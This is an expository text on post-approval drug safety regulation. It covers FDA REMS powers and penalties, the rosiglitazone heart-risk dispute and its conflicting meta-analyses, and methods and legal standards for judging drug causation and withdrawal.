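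When the FDA requires a REMS for a drug already on sale, the company normally has 120 days to propose one, though the FDA can set a shorter period. The agency then has 180 days to review the proposal, which brings the total to about ten months. Under a special dispute procedure, the company can challenge particular elements of the REMS, but not the decision to require one, before the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of federal scientists and health practitioners that advises the FDA. The board gives its recommendation within five days of meeting on the dispute.

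After 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, the company must assess whether the programme is working. These assessments are useful because a restriction can fail even if everyone follows the rules. For example, the liver tests might detect damage too late to stop it.

In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, Graham (2004) argued that the FDA should have banned the high-dose version of Vioxx. With the power to require a REMS, the agency could have kept that version on sale but limited who could prescribe it and which patients could receive it. It would first have had to conclude that the drug was too dangerous to sell without those limits.

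### Fines and the ban on sale

A company that violates a study, label or REMS requirement may not ship the drug across state lines, which in practice keeps it off the national market. The company also faces civil penalties, which the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* caps at $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding.

The penalties grow if the company continues the violation after written notice. It owes $250,000 for the first 30 days, $500,000 for the next 30, and $1 million for each 30 days after that, up to a total of $10 million. A single continuing violation would reach that limit after about 11 months. A drug with annual sales of $1 billion brings in $10 million in less than four days, so the fine alone would not deter its manufacturer.

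The FDA must offer a company a hearing before imposing a penalty. A company that has had a hearing can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The ban on sale is a much greater threat, but it would also take the drug away from patients. The FDA could credibly threaten to ban one of many similar painkillers. It would be more reluctant to ban the only treatment for a fatal disease, and the manufacturer would know that.

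### Trial results and active surveillance

Some of the evidence about Vioxx came from trials that Merck had not published. The Institute of Medicine found that the results companies posted voluntarily varied greatly in completeness, and asked Congress to require companies to register trials and post a summary of the results. The 2007 Act made it a legal duty to submit such information to a public database.

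The initial penalty for breaking these rules is at most $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding. If the company does not correct the problem within 30 days of being notified, it can owe up to another $10,000 a day. It has the same right to a hearing and a court appeal as with the other civil penalties.

Public summaries let outside researchers count trials and combine their main results. But they don't necessarily include individual patient records, which researchers may need to check whether a company counted every heart attack.

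The mandate for active surveillance, which led to Sentinel, applies to the FDA rather than to manufacturers. The agency must also publish summaries of what it learns about serious side effects. Manufacturers have nothing to contest until the FDA uses the findings to require something of them.

### Did the Act shorten delays?

The best argument that the FDA's power to order label changes has sped up warnings is that it gives companies more reason to compromise over wording. In 2001, Merck could reject a proposal and keep its old label. A company today knows that the FDA can impose a text after 75 days, so it may accept a reasonable compromise even if the FDA never issues an order.

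This also makes the number of orders a poor measure of success. If 19 of 20 companies agree to a change before the deadline and one receives an order, the Act may have hastened all 20 changes or only one. A better test would compare the time from the FDA's first request to the new label for similar risks before and after 2007. Vioxx can't represent the earlier period, because people remember it partly because the negotiation took so long.

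Critics can argue that the Act created a new source of delay, which is waiting for studies to finish. Once a company has promised an answer in five years, both it and the FDA can cite the study as a reason to wait, and the study may never provide that answer. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* examines a related requirement for drugs approved on early evidence. It counts a requirement as fulfilled if the company met it or the FDA released the company from it. A release ends the obligation but doesn't necessarily settle whether the drug works or is safe.

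Many required studies begin without a new suspicion about a drug on sale. Nearly all of the FDA's recent findings that Sentinel was insufficient came before approval, which suggests that the agency requires studies mainly to fill gaps it already knows about at that point. Starting the studies then saves time if a harm later emerges. It may also make regulators more willing to approve a drug with those gaps.

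Under the Act, the FDA can order a label warning about what is already known without waiting for a study, and can require a trial to settle the rest. Studies prolong the danger to patients only if regulators treat them as a substitute for a warning. The Act probably shortened negotiations with companies much more than it shortened the time the FDA takes to reach its own decisions.

### Withdrawal after 2007

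The Act did not create a quick way to withdraw a drug. Its ban on sale applies only to companies that break a requirement. If a company obeys every order but insists that its drug is safe enough to sell, the FDA must still use the older withdrawal procedure, in which the company can demand a hearing.

The original Act connected the new powers to withdrawal in one respect. If the FDA thought there might be grounds to withdraw a drug with a REMS, it could order the company to assess the programme within 15 days. Congress removed that provision in 2012.

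The FDA can now restrict a drug that it might otherwise withdraw. This can preserve a treatment for patients who have no other option. It can also keep the drug on sale for longer while the FDA finds out whether the restrictions work, and the first required assessment may not arrive for 18 months.

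## Rosiglitazone and the conflicting analyses of its trials

On 23 September 2010 the FDA used its new powers to restrict rosiglitazone (Avandia), a treatment for type 2 diabetes that several analyses had linked to heart attacks. The same day, the EMA recommended suspending it throughout the EU. Three years later the FDA lifted its restrictions on prescribing and dispensing. The agency never withdrew rosiglitazone for safety reasons, and *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that it was still available in the United States.

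The two agencies had largely the same evidence. The trials had recorded so few heart attacks that whether the drug appeared to raise the risk depended on how analysts combined the results, and the one large trial of the drug's effect on the heart had a weak design.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rosiglitazone |
| October 1999 | The EMA's committee rejects it |
| July 2000 | The EU authorises it, and the manufacturer agrees to run a heart-safety trial |
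| 21 May 2007 | A meta-analysis links it to heart attacks |
| November 2007 | The FDA adds a boxed warning |
| June 2009 | *The Lancet* publishes the heart-safety trial, RECORD |
| July 2010 | The FDA's advisers split over what to do |
| 23 September 2010 | The FDA restricts the drug and the EMA recommends suspension |
| June 2013 | The FDA's advisers favour looser restrictions |
| November 2013 | The FDA lifts the restrictions on prescribing and dispensing |

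### Early concerns

The FDA approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. Nobody had shown that it prevented heart disease, the main cause of death in people with diabetes. In *Rosiglitazone*, Nissen (2013) points to two worrying results from the studies before approval. The drug raised LDL cholesterol by an average of 18.6%, and the hazard ratio for ischaemic events (those caused by a blocked blood supply) was 1.8 (0.9–3.6).

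European regulators were more doubtful. Cohen (2010) reports in *Rosiglitazone* that 14 of the 25 votes on the EMA's committee were against the drug in 1999. The committee reversed its decision the next year after an appeal, although one member, Silvio Garattini, said it had received no new evidence. It allowed rosiglitazone only as an addition to other diabetes drugs and asked the manufacturer for a long trial of heart safety.

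The American diabetes specialist John Buse voiced concerns about rosiglitazone in 1999. Health Imaging's *Senate report alleges GSK has used intimidation over Avandia woes* quotes Senate investigators who described "an orchestrated plan to stifle" his opinion. *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the industry sought to reassure financial analysts with a letter saying that Buse's remarks had been taken out of context. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), later conceded that it could perhaps have dealt with him better, but otherwise denied the allegations.

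In 2004 the World Health Organization noticed a signal of heart disease in its reports on rosiglitazone and alerted GSK. The company pooled its own trials and in 2005 found 29% more ischaemic events with the drug, an increase that was not statistically significant. In 2006 it found 31% more, and it gave the results to the FDA and the EMA that year. European regulators soon added a caution to the product information, but critics accused the FDA of doing too little to alert the public. Rosiglitazone sales were then about $3 billion a year.

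In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to settle a range of US charges, including withholding the results of two studies of rosiglitazone's cardiovascular safety.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

To settle a lawsuit in which New York accused it of hiding a possible suicide risk from the antidepressant paroxetine, GSK agreed to post summaries of its trials online. This let outside researchers examine its rosiglitazone trials as well. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, used those summaries, FDA documents and published articles to combine the results of 42 trials involving 27,843 patients. Of these trials, 27 had never appeared in a journal.

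The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43 (1.03–1.98), or about 43% more heart attacks with rosiglitazone, since an odds ratio is almost the same as a relative risk for events this rare. The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was 1.64 (0.98–2.74).

The raw counts seem to contradict this. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups (0.59%). The reason is that the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. In one group of 35 mostly short trials, 9,502 patients took rosiglitazone and 5,961 did not. In ADOPT, a much longer trial, only 1,456 took rosiglitazone and 2,895 took other drugs. The comparison groups therefore contained more of the patients whom investigators had followed long enough to see heart attacks. An invented example with two trials shows the effect:

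| | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks in the control group | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 1.5 |
| Long trial | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 1.5 |
| Simple total | 21 of 3,000 (0.70%) | 22 of 3,000 (0.73%) | 0.95 |

The drug raises the risk by half in both trials, but adding the trials' numbers together makes it look slightly protective. A meta-analysis avoids this mistake by comparing patients only with others in the same trial and then combining the comparisons.

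Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which suits rare events. Suppose a trial has *N* patients, *n* of them on the drug, and *m* heart attacks in total. If the drug has no effect, the expected number of heart attacks among those taking it is *E* = *m* × *n*/*N*. The analyst subtracts *E* from the observed number, *O*, and calculates *V*, the variance of *O*, which measures how much it would vary by chance. The combined result is:

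ln(odds ratio) = sum of (*O* − *E*) / sum of *V*

In the example, the two trials have 0.67 and 3.33 more heart attacks on the drug than expected, a total of 4. The variances add up to 9.46, so the odds ratio is e^(4/9.46), or about 1.5.

The same formula shows how fragile the 2007 result was. Applied to the published interval, it gives about 13 more heart attacks than expected in the rosiglitazone groups. If a review committee had rejected three of the heart attacks in those groups, the interval's lower limit would have fallen to about 1. Only one of the trials had a documented review of this kind. Most of the trials were short, and none of their investigators had set out to study heart disease. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged these limits and called for GSK to release the full data.

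### Trials with no heart attacks

Nissen and Wolski left out six otherwise eligible trials that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. This makes no difference in the Peto method, because when *m* is zero, *O*, *E* and *V* are also zero, and the trial adds nothing to either sum.

Critics objected that trials in which nobody in either group had a heart attack are still evidence that heart attacks were rare on the drug. Such trials cannot show whether the drug multiplies the risk by 1 or by 1.5, but they do help analysts estimate how many extra heart attacks to expect per thousand patients. This measure is called the risk difference, the risk on the drug minus the risk without it.

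Some methods include trials with no heart attacks by adding half a heart attack to each group, along with half a patient who did not have one. This can introduce an error when the groups differ in size. If such a trial had 200 patients on the drug and 100 controls, the correction would produce an odds ratio of about 0.5, as if the drug halved the risk, only because its group was larger. A better correction adjusts for group size and gives a ratio of 1. Wallach and colleagues consistently obtained higher estimates of harm when they used this better correction.

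Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, went back to GSK's website and found 12 more eligible trials with neither outcome, which brought the total to 54. They then repeated the analysis in several reasonable ways:

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Original 42 trials, odds ratio | 1.43 (p = 0.03) | 1.64 (p = 0.06) |
| With early results from RECORD added, odds ratio | 1.35 (p = 0.02) | 1.08 (p = 0.64) |
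| Only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference in treatment, odds ratio | Higher than the original (p = 0.01) | Higher than the original (p = 0.03) |
| All 54 trials, risk difference | Increase (p = 0.06) | Increase (p = 0.16) |

An analyst could therefore report either a significant or a non-significant increase in heart attacks without doing anything improper. The choice of which events to count also affected whether the result was significant. Another team combined four trials that lasted at least a year and reported a relative risk of heart attack of 1.42 (1.06–1.93). When Friedrich and colleagues counted events in those trials by Nissen and Wolski's rules, and included only adjudicated events from RECORD, the p-value rose to 0.07.

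The difference between p-values of 0.03 and 0.07 is small, and almost all of the estimates for heart attack suggested an increased risk. The apparent increase in cardiovascular death was much less stable, falling from 64% to 8% when a single trial was added.

### The split within the FDA

In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischaemic events, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. But only one of the 23 thought the drug should leave the market, Pink Sheet reported.

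The FDA's own staff also disagreed, according to *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012). The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology wanted to withdraw the drug. It accepted that the evidence was not definitive but thought a risk of heart attacks was too serious to tolerate while the uncertainty lasted. The Office of New Drugs thought the evidence was too weak for withdrawal and preferred a stronger label and a new trial. Both offices had read the same studies, so they disagreed mainly about how much uncertainty patients should bear.

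Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, kept rosiglitazone on sale with a boxed warning that described the evidence on heart attacks as inconclusive. The FDA also advised against combining the drug with insulin, because a meta-analysis by its staff had found more heart failure and ischaemia in patients who took both. At the end of the same year, the EMA lifted its ban on that combination.

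### The RECORD trial

European regulators had asked for the RECORD trial in 2000. Its investigators enrolled 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, two older kinds of diabetes drug. They randomly assigned patients to add either rosiglitazone or the older drug they were not already taking, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years.

The primary outcome was cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for a cardiovascular problem. According to Cohen, this occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the hazard ratio as 0.99 (0.85–1.16). For heart attack alone, it was 1.14 (0.80–1.63), which is compatible with both no effect and Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 1.43.

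The primary outcome also included heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. In an interim analysis, heart failure was more than twice as common with rosiglitazone (hazard ratio 2.15, 1.30–3.57). If the totals were still equal, other cardiovascular events must have been somewhat less common in the rosiglitazone group. That difference could reflect a real benefit, chance, or missing events.

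Missing events were a particular worry because RECORD was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. That knowledge could affect whether a doctor admitted a patient to hospital or sent a case of chest pain to the adjudication committee as a possible heart attack. RECORD was also a non-inferiority trial, in which GSK needed to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the older drugs. Lost patients and overlooked events can make two treatments look alike, which in such a trial favours the company.

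In October 2009 the FDA asked one of its medical officers, Thomas Marciniak, to check the cardiovascular events. Most patients' files ran to hundreds of pages, so he examined 549 case reports, 100 of them chosen at random and the rest involving disputes over adjudication. He found 70 serious problems, and those that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered the others by four to one. In eight cases the investigators had failed to refer a possible event to the committee, and all eight patients were taking rosiglitazone. If such failures were equally likely in both groups, the chance of all eight occurring in the same group would be less than 1%.

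Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group would have raised the relative risk to 1.4 and made it statistically significant. However, he had found far fewer than 15 unreferred events. Other FDA reviewers later pointed out that he had not been properly blinded to which drug each patient took. A reviewer who expects to find bias may look harder at one group's files. GSK said that an FDA inspection had found no systematic problem that would make the data unreliable.

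### The decisions of 2010

The FDA's 33 advisers met again in July 2010. Twelve voted to withdraw rosiglitazone. BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010) reports that ten wanted new limits on its use and another ten would have kept it on sale with its existing or an updated label. The two FDA offices still held their 2007 positions.

Woodcock again took a position between them. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, she wrote that the evidence of a risk was "not robust or consistent", but that several kinds of data raised concern and nothing reliable refuted them. She did not think RECORD could refute them, because it was open-label. Patients could also take pioglitazone (Actos), a similar drug without the same signal. The FDA therefore limited rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their diabetes with other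 medicines.

The EMA had no comparable way to control who received the drug. It had already told doctors not to prescribe rosiglitazone to patients with heart failure, but a study suggested that some did anyway. It could not identify a practical measure that would work better, so it recommended suspension. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, attributed the different decisions to the agencies' different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that this was only part of the explanation. By keeping the drug on sale, the FDA implied that its benefits outweighed its risks for some patients, whereas the EMA could find no such group.

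They also argue that the evidence had not become much clearer since 2007. Both agencies could postpone a drastic decision in 2007 until RECORD finished, but by 2010 the trial had ended without settling the matter.

### The end of the TIDE trial

The FDA had already ordered GSK to run a larger trial called TIDE, a blinded comparison of rosiglitazone, pioglitazone and placebo planned for 16,000 people. About 1,100 had enrolled when the agency stopped the trial in 2010, according to BioWorld.

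David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had criticised the agency over Vioxx, had urged it to stop TIDE on ethical grounds, because patients assigned to rosiglitazone would face a suspected risk of heart attack when they could have taken pioglitazone instead. Two senators asked in the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus, Grassley Release Finance Committee Report on Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) why the trial was continuing when the FDA had estimated that the drug had caused about 83,000 excess heart attacks.

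That estimate assumed a relative risk of about 1.4. With a relative risk of 1.09, the same calculation gives roughly 19,000. The senators cited the higher figure as a reason to stop the TIDE trial, which could have measured the relative risk.

The advisers had voted 19 to 11 to let TIDE continue. The case for continuing was strong if rosiglitazone stayed in wide use, because millions of patients would otherwise run the same risk without anybody learning from it. The case became weaker once the FDA decided to restrict the drug to a few patients with no good alternative. But according to MDedge's *FDA*, the agency also justified ending TIDE by saying that a new review of RECORD should provide the answers it needed. That expectation was too optimistic. At the 2013 meeting, several advisers regretted the loss of the trial. Newer diabetes drugs were available by then, and one adviser thought that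 restarting it would be neither feasible nor ethical.

### Duke's readjudication and the 2013 reversal

In 2010 the FDA required GSK to commission an independent readjudication of RECORD, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. Its reviewers went back to individual patients' records and judged the events again to find deaths, heart attacks and strokes that the original committee had misclassified or never received.

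The new results confirmed the original ones. According to CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013), FDA reviewers called the review of deaths comprehensive, and senior officials described the mortality data as reassuring. Marciniak, the one exception, still considered the data unreliable and argued that reliance on industry funding disqualified Duke.

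Duke could correct a wrong diagnosis if the evidence was in the file, but it could not find heart attacks that nobody had recorded, follow up patients who had left the trial years earlier, or undo the effect of doctors knowing who took which drug. Deaths are harder to overlook than heart attacks, so the mortality result deserves more confidence. Kenneth Mahaffey, who led the review, conceded that RECORD did not provide strong evidence that rosiglitazone was safe.

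The FDA's advisers met in June 2013. CardioExchange's *FDA Advisory Panel Backs Looser Restrictions on Avandia* (2013) gives their votes:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Loosen the restrictions | 13 |
| Remove the restrictions | 7 |
| Keep the restrictions | 5 |
| Withdraw the drug | 1 |

The change since 2010 came partly from a change in the panel's membership. Sixteen of the 33 earlier advisers did not take part, and by CardioExchange's rough count most of them had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug. The FDA then went further than the largest group of advisers had recommended and removed the limits on prescribing and dispensing. Few patients were affected, because annual US prescriptions had fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

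Steven Nissen objected that Duke had relied on files supplied by GSK, which made a result similar to the original "a foregone conclusion". He regarded RECORD as a flawed outlier and said that the meta-analyses showed a 40–80% increase in heart attacks, with nearly all the observational studies also finding an increase. His criticism of the files is fair for events that investigators never recorded, but not for those they misclassified. The other evidence was less consistent than he suggested. Pouwels and van Grootheest found that observational studies comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone agreed less about ischaemic heart disease than about deaths.

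### What the patient records support

GSK later gave outside researchers access to individual patient records from many of its trials. Wallach and colleagues used records from 33 trials with 21,156 patients, and added summary results from 103 other trials. Their analysis did not include RECORD.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, 33 trials with patient records | Odds ratio with the other trials added |
|---|---|---|
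| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) | Not calculated |
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) | 1.12 (0.72–1.74) |
| Other death | 1.18 (0.60–2.30) | Not calculated |

The patient records also showed that the earlier summaries were incomplete. Wallach and colleagues could compare the two sources for 29 trials, and the patient records contained more heart attacks in 26 of them and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. In most of the trials, though, even the patient records may have lacked outcomes for people who dropped out.

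The evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure is strong. The increased risk appears in the pooled trials and in RECORD, and the drug is known to make patients retain fluid, which explains how it could cause heart failure. Observational studies also show an increased risk. In *The risk of heart failure*, rosiglitazone users had a relative risk of 1.42 (1.21–1.66) compared with metformin users.

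Rosiglitazone may modestly increase the risk of heart attack, but this is unproven. The best estimates of the increase are now between 9% and 17%, well below the 43% estimated in 2007, and both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect. The intervals also make a doubling of the risk very unlikely. Pooling many small trials cannot establish whether an increase this small is real, and even a trial as large as TIDE might not have done so.

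The trials do not show that rosiglitazone increases deaths compared with older diabetes drugs or placebo. Including the trials that had no cardiovascular deaths brings the odds ratio for such deaths to 1.00 (0.74–1.33), so a moderate increase remains possible. The evidence on whether patients live longer on pioglitazone comes mainly from observational studies, which are prone to confounding.

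## Burden of proof and causality in drug-safety decisions

The rosiglitazone dispute was only partly about whether the drug caused heart attacks. Arguments about drug safety often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether a drug caused one patient's illness, whether it causes that illness in general, and whether the evidence justifies action. Vioxx raises the risk of heart attack, but no doctor can tell whether it caused a particular user's heart attack. A regulator may also have good reason to restrict a drug that later turns out to be harmless.

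### Whether the drug harmed this patient

In the invented case described earlier, a Spanish patient's skin turned yellow three weeks after she started a new blood-pressure drug. Suppose her doctor stops that drug but not her statin, and her liver recovers within a month. Tests rule out hepatitis and gallstones. But she had also just finished a course of antibiotics, and some antibiotics can damage the liver weeks after the last tablet.

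Many assessors would classify her case on the WHO-UMC scale, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed with national reporting centres. It has six categories:

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and recovery; no other disease or drug explains the event; the event is a specific disorder or a recognised drug effect; it returns when the patient retakes the drug, if that evidence is needed |
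| Probable | Reasonable timing and recovery; another cause is unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it |

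Her case is "possible" because the antibiotics could explain the jaundice. If her doctor found that she had never taken them, the case would become "probable". It would be unlikely to become "certain" even if she retook the drug and the jaundice came back, because that category requires a more specific event than jaundice, which has many causes.

The Naranjo score, published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drug-induced liver injury, lists the points for each answer, with "Do not know" always scoring 0.

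| Question | Yes | No | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient retook the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
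| Was there a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not measured) |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not known) |
| Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". Without the antibiotics her score would be 6. If the jaundice then returned when she took the drug again, it would be 8, which is still "probable". Two published reports of the same reaction in other people would raise it to 9, or "definite", without any change in her own illness. The score therefore depends partly on whether doctors already believe that the drug can cause this reaction.

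Assessors often disagree even when they use the same questions. LiverTox cites a comparison in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver injuries. They agreed on 45% of cases with the Naranjo score and 72% with a scale designed for liver injury. The Uppsala centre warns that no such system can prove a connection between a drug and an event or accurately measure how likely that connection is.

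These methods work worst for common illnesses. A Vioxx user's heart attack could hardly rank above "possible", since heart disease is always another explanation. A thousand such reports would all be "possible", whether the drug had caused none of the heart attacks or half of them. Studies of groups can at least estimate the average share of cases among users that would not have occurred without the drug:

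excess share = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

At a relative risk of 1.5, a third of users' heart attacks are excess cases. At 1.79, the figure from the APPROVe trial, the share is 44%, and it exceeds half only when the relative risk is above 2. This calculation doesn't identify which patients the drug harmed, and it can miss people whose heart attacks the drug merely brought forward.

### Whether the drug causes the harm in general

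The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked when an association that chance is unlikely to explain should count as cause and effect. He offered nine considerations, which apply to drugs as well as to the workplace hazards he was discussing:

| Consideration | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | Heart attacks were five times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen in VIGOR |
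| Consistency | Have different people found it in different circumstances? | Lenz and McBride independently linked thalidomide to birth defects |
| Specificity | Is the association limited to particular people and illnesses? | Limb malformations increased in Hamburg, but other malformations did not |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Thalidomide caused malformations only in a short period of early pregnancy |
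| Biological gradient | Does more of the drug mean more harm? | The risk of nerve damage rose with the dose of thalidomide |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Vioxx reduced a substance that stops platelets from clumping |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known about the illness? | Thousands of cases occurred in West Germany, where thalidomide was sold, and none in East Germany |
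| Experiment | What happens when the exposure stops or restarts? | Six patients became ill again when they retook levamisole |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence about another drug in pregnancy would be convincing |

Hill put strength of association first because a large effect is hard to explain in other ways. Smokers died of lung cancer nine or ten times as often as non-smokers, so any hidden cause would have to be very closely tied to smoking, and researchers should be able to find it. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, which a difference in diet or exercise could more easily explain. The evidence on thalidomide resembles that on smoking and lung cancer, while the evidence on Vioxx is closer to that on smoking and heart disease.

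Repeated findings can mislead if every study has the same flaw. In Hill's example, researchers ask patients having surgery for a perforated ulcer and patients having a hernia repaired about recent crises at home. People whose marriage has just broken down may postpone a hernia operation, but they can't postpone treatment for the ulcer. Crises will therefore appear to cause ulcers however often researchers repeat the comparison. Hill gave more weight to similar results from different methods. By that standard, a trial and an observational study with similar results for a drug are stronger evidence than two similar database studies.

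Austin Bradford Hill did not believe in "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". None of his nine considerations can prove causation on its own and none is indispensable, although the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland later made an exception for temporality, since a cause has to come before its effect. A regulator who insisted on a known mechanism would reject associations that are new to science, and one who insisted on animal evidence would have cleared arsenic, which causes skin cancer in people but had never been shown to do so in any other animal. Counting how many considerations a drug meets would give a weak analogy as much weight as a twentyfold risk. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, researchers sometimes apply the considerations to a single study, which can't show whether other studies agree.

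Hill wanted readers to ask whether any other explanation fits the facts at least as well as cause and effect. For VIGOR, the rival explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

### Legal tests for warnings and withdrawals

Regulators need less evidence to add a warning than to withdraw a drug. In the US, 21 CFR § 201.57 (2017) sets the tests for labels, and 21 U.S.C. § 355 sets those for approval and withdrawal. In the EU, Article 116 of the main medicines directive covers changing, suspending or revoking an authorisation.

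| Decision | Test |
|---|---|
| US approval | The FDA must refuse if the tests do not show that the drug is safe |
| US warning | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
| US contraindication (a situation in which nobody should use the drug) | A known hazard whose risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
| US withdrawal | Evidence that the drug is unsafe, or new evidence that, together with the old, shows it is "not shown to be safe" |
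| US immediate suspension | An imminent hazard to public health |
| EU change, suspension or revocation | Regulators consider the drug harmful or ineffective, or its balance of risks and benefits unfavourable |

A US drug label must warn of a significant hazard as soon as reasonable evidence exists, and "a causal relationship need not have been definitely established". A boxed warning ordinarily requires clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough. An earlier version of the rule on warnings applied when the FDA and Merck were negotiating over Vioxx, so the standard of proof was low enough for a warning, but the FDA could not impose the wording.

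The phrase "reasonable evidence" is vague. INHN, a network for the history of drugs in psychiatry, says that as far as it knows, no regulator has ever defined or quantified it. The vagueness gives the FDA room to act early on a serious harm, but it also lets a company argue that the evidence isn't reasonable yet.

In the Artegodan case, the EU courts considered how much proof is needed to withdraw a drug. In 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw a group of amphetamine-like slimming drugs, including amfepramone, because experts no longer thought short-term weight loss was a sufficient benefit. Artegodan, which sold amfepramone, and other companies challenged the order, and the Court of First Instance annulled it in November 2002.

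The court held that regulators must prove their case for withdrawal. They don't have to resolve scientific uncertainty, but they need solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety or efficacy. The Commission had changed its view of what counted as a worthwhile benefit but had no new data, and the court found this insufficient. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on the narrower ground that the Commission lacked the power to issue the order. Amfepramone was still on sale in some countries in 2022, when the EMA recommended withdrawing it, partly because doctors were prescribing it for longer than the authorised period.

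### Who has to prove what after approval

Before approval, missing evidence counts against the company, which is why Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide's approval. Once a drug is approved, the FDA needs new evidence to withdraw it.

However, US law doesn't shift the whole burden to the agency. The phrase "not shown to be safe" means the FDA can win without proving that the drug is dangerous. In a case reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), a federal appeals court set aside the withdrawal of pellets of the hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) for livestock. The court explained that the FDA must first present new evidence that casts doubt on the drug's safety, and only then must the manufacturer show that the drug is safe.

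The company usually holds much of the evidence the FDA would need to withdraw a drug. If regulators act only when they find new evidence, a company gains by not looking for it or by sharing it slowly. The law therefore makes certain failures to keep or share records grounds for withdrawal on their own, though this helps only if the FDA finds out what is missing. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lists refusing the FDA access to required records, repeatedly failing to submit required reports, and leaving a company-sponsored study out of an application without explanation.

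### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

Ordinary withdrawal requires notice and the offer of a hearing, and the drug can stay on sale in the meantime. If there is an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend approval at once and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The law forbids the secretary to delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

In 1977 the government used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA's advisers had recommended removing it in October 1976, and the agency began ordinary proceedings in May 1977. In July the secretary, Joseph Califano, declared an imminent hazard and gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments. The ordinary process did not finish until November 1978, so the suspension removed the drug from general use about a year earlier.

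Seven diabetes specialists and six of the 385,000 or so US patients taking phenformin sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) let the suspension stand. Califano had weighed five things:

- how severe the harm could be while ordinary proceedings continued
- how likely it was to occur in that time
- what removing the drug suddenly would do to patients already taking it
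- how likely the drug was to lose approval in the end
- whether some other measure would protect the public

On this reading, a hazard that has existed for years can still be "imminent" if waiting for the usual procedure would expose people to serious harm.

Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* gives the estimated risk of death from phenformin as 60 to 1,000 per million users. For 385,000 patients, that is 23 to 385 deaths. A later secretary, Margaret Heckler, used the phenformin decision as a benchmark when she refused to suspend the painkiller phenylbutazone. She found that its risk of death from two blood disorders was within the range accepted in that decision. A fixed death rate is a poor benchmark on its own because it leaves out the drug's benefits and the alternatives.

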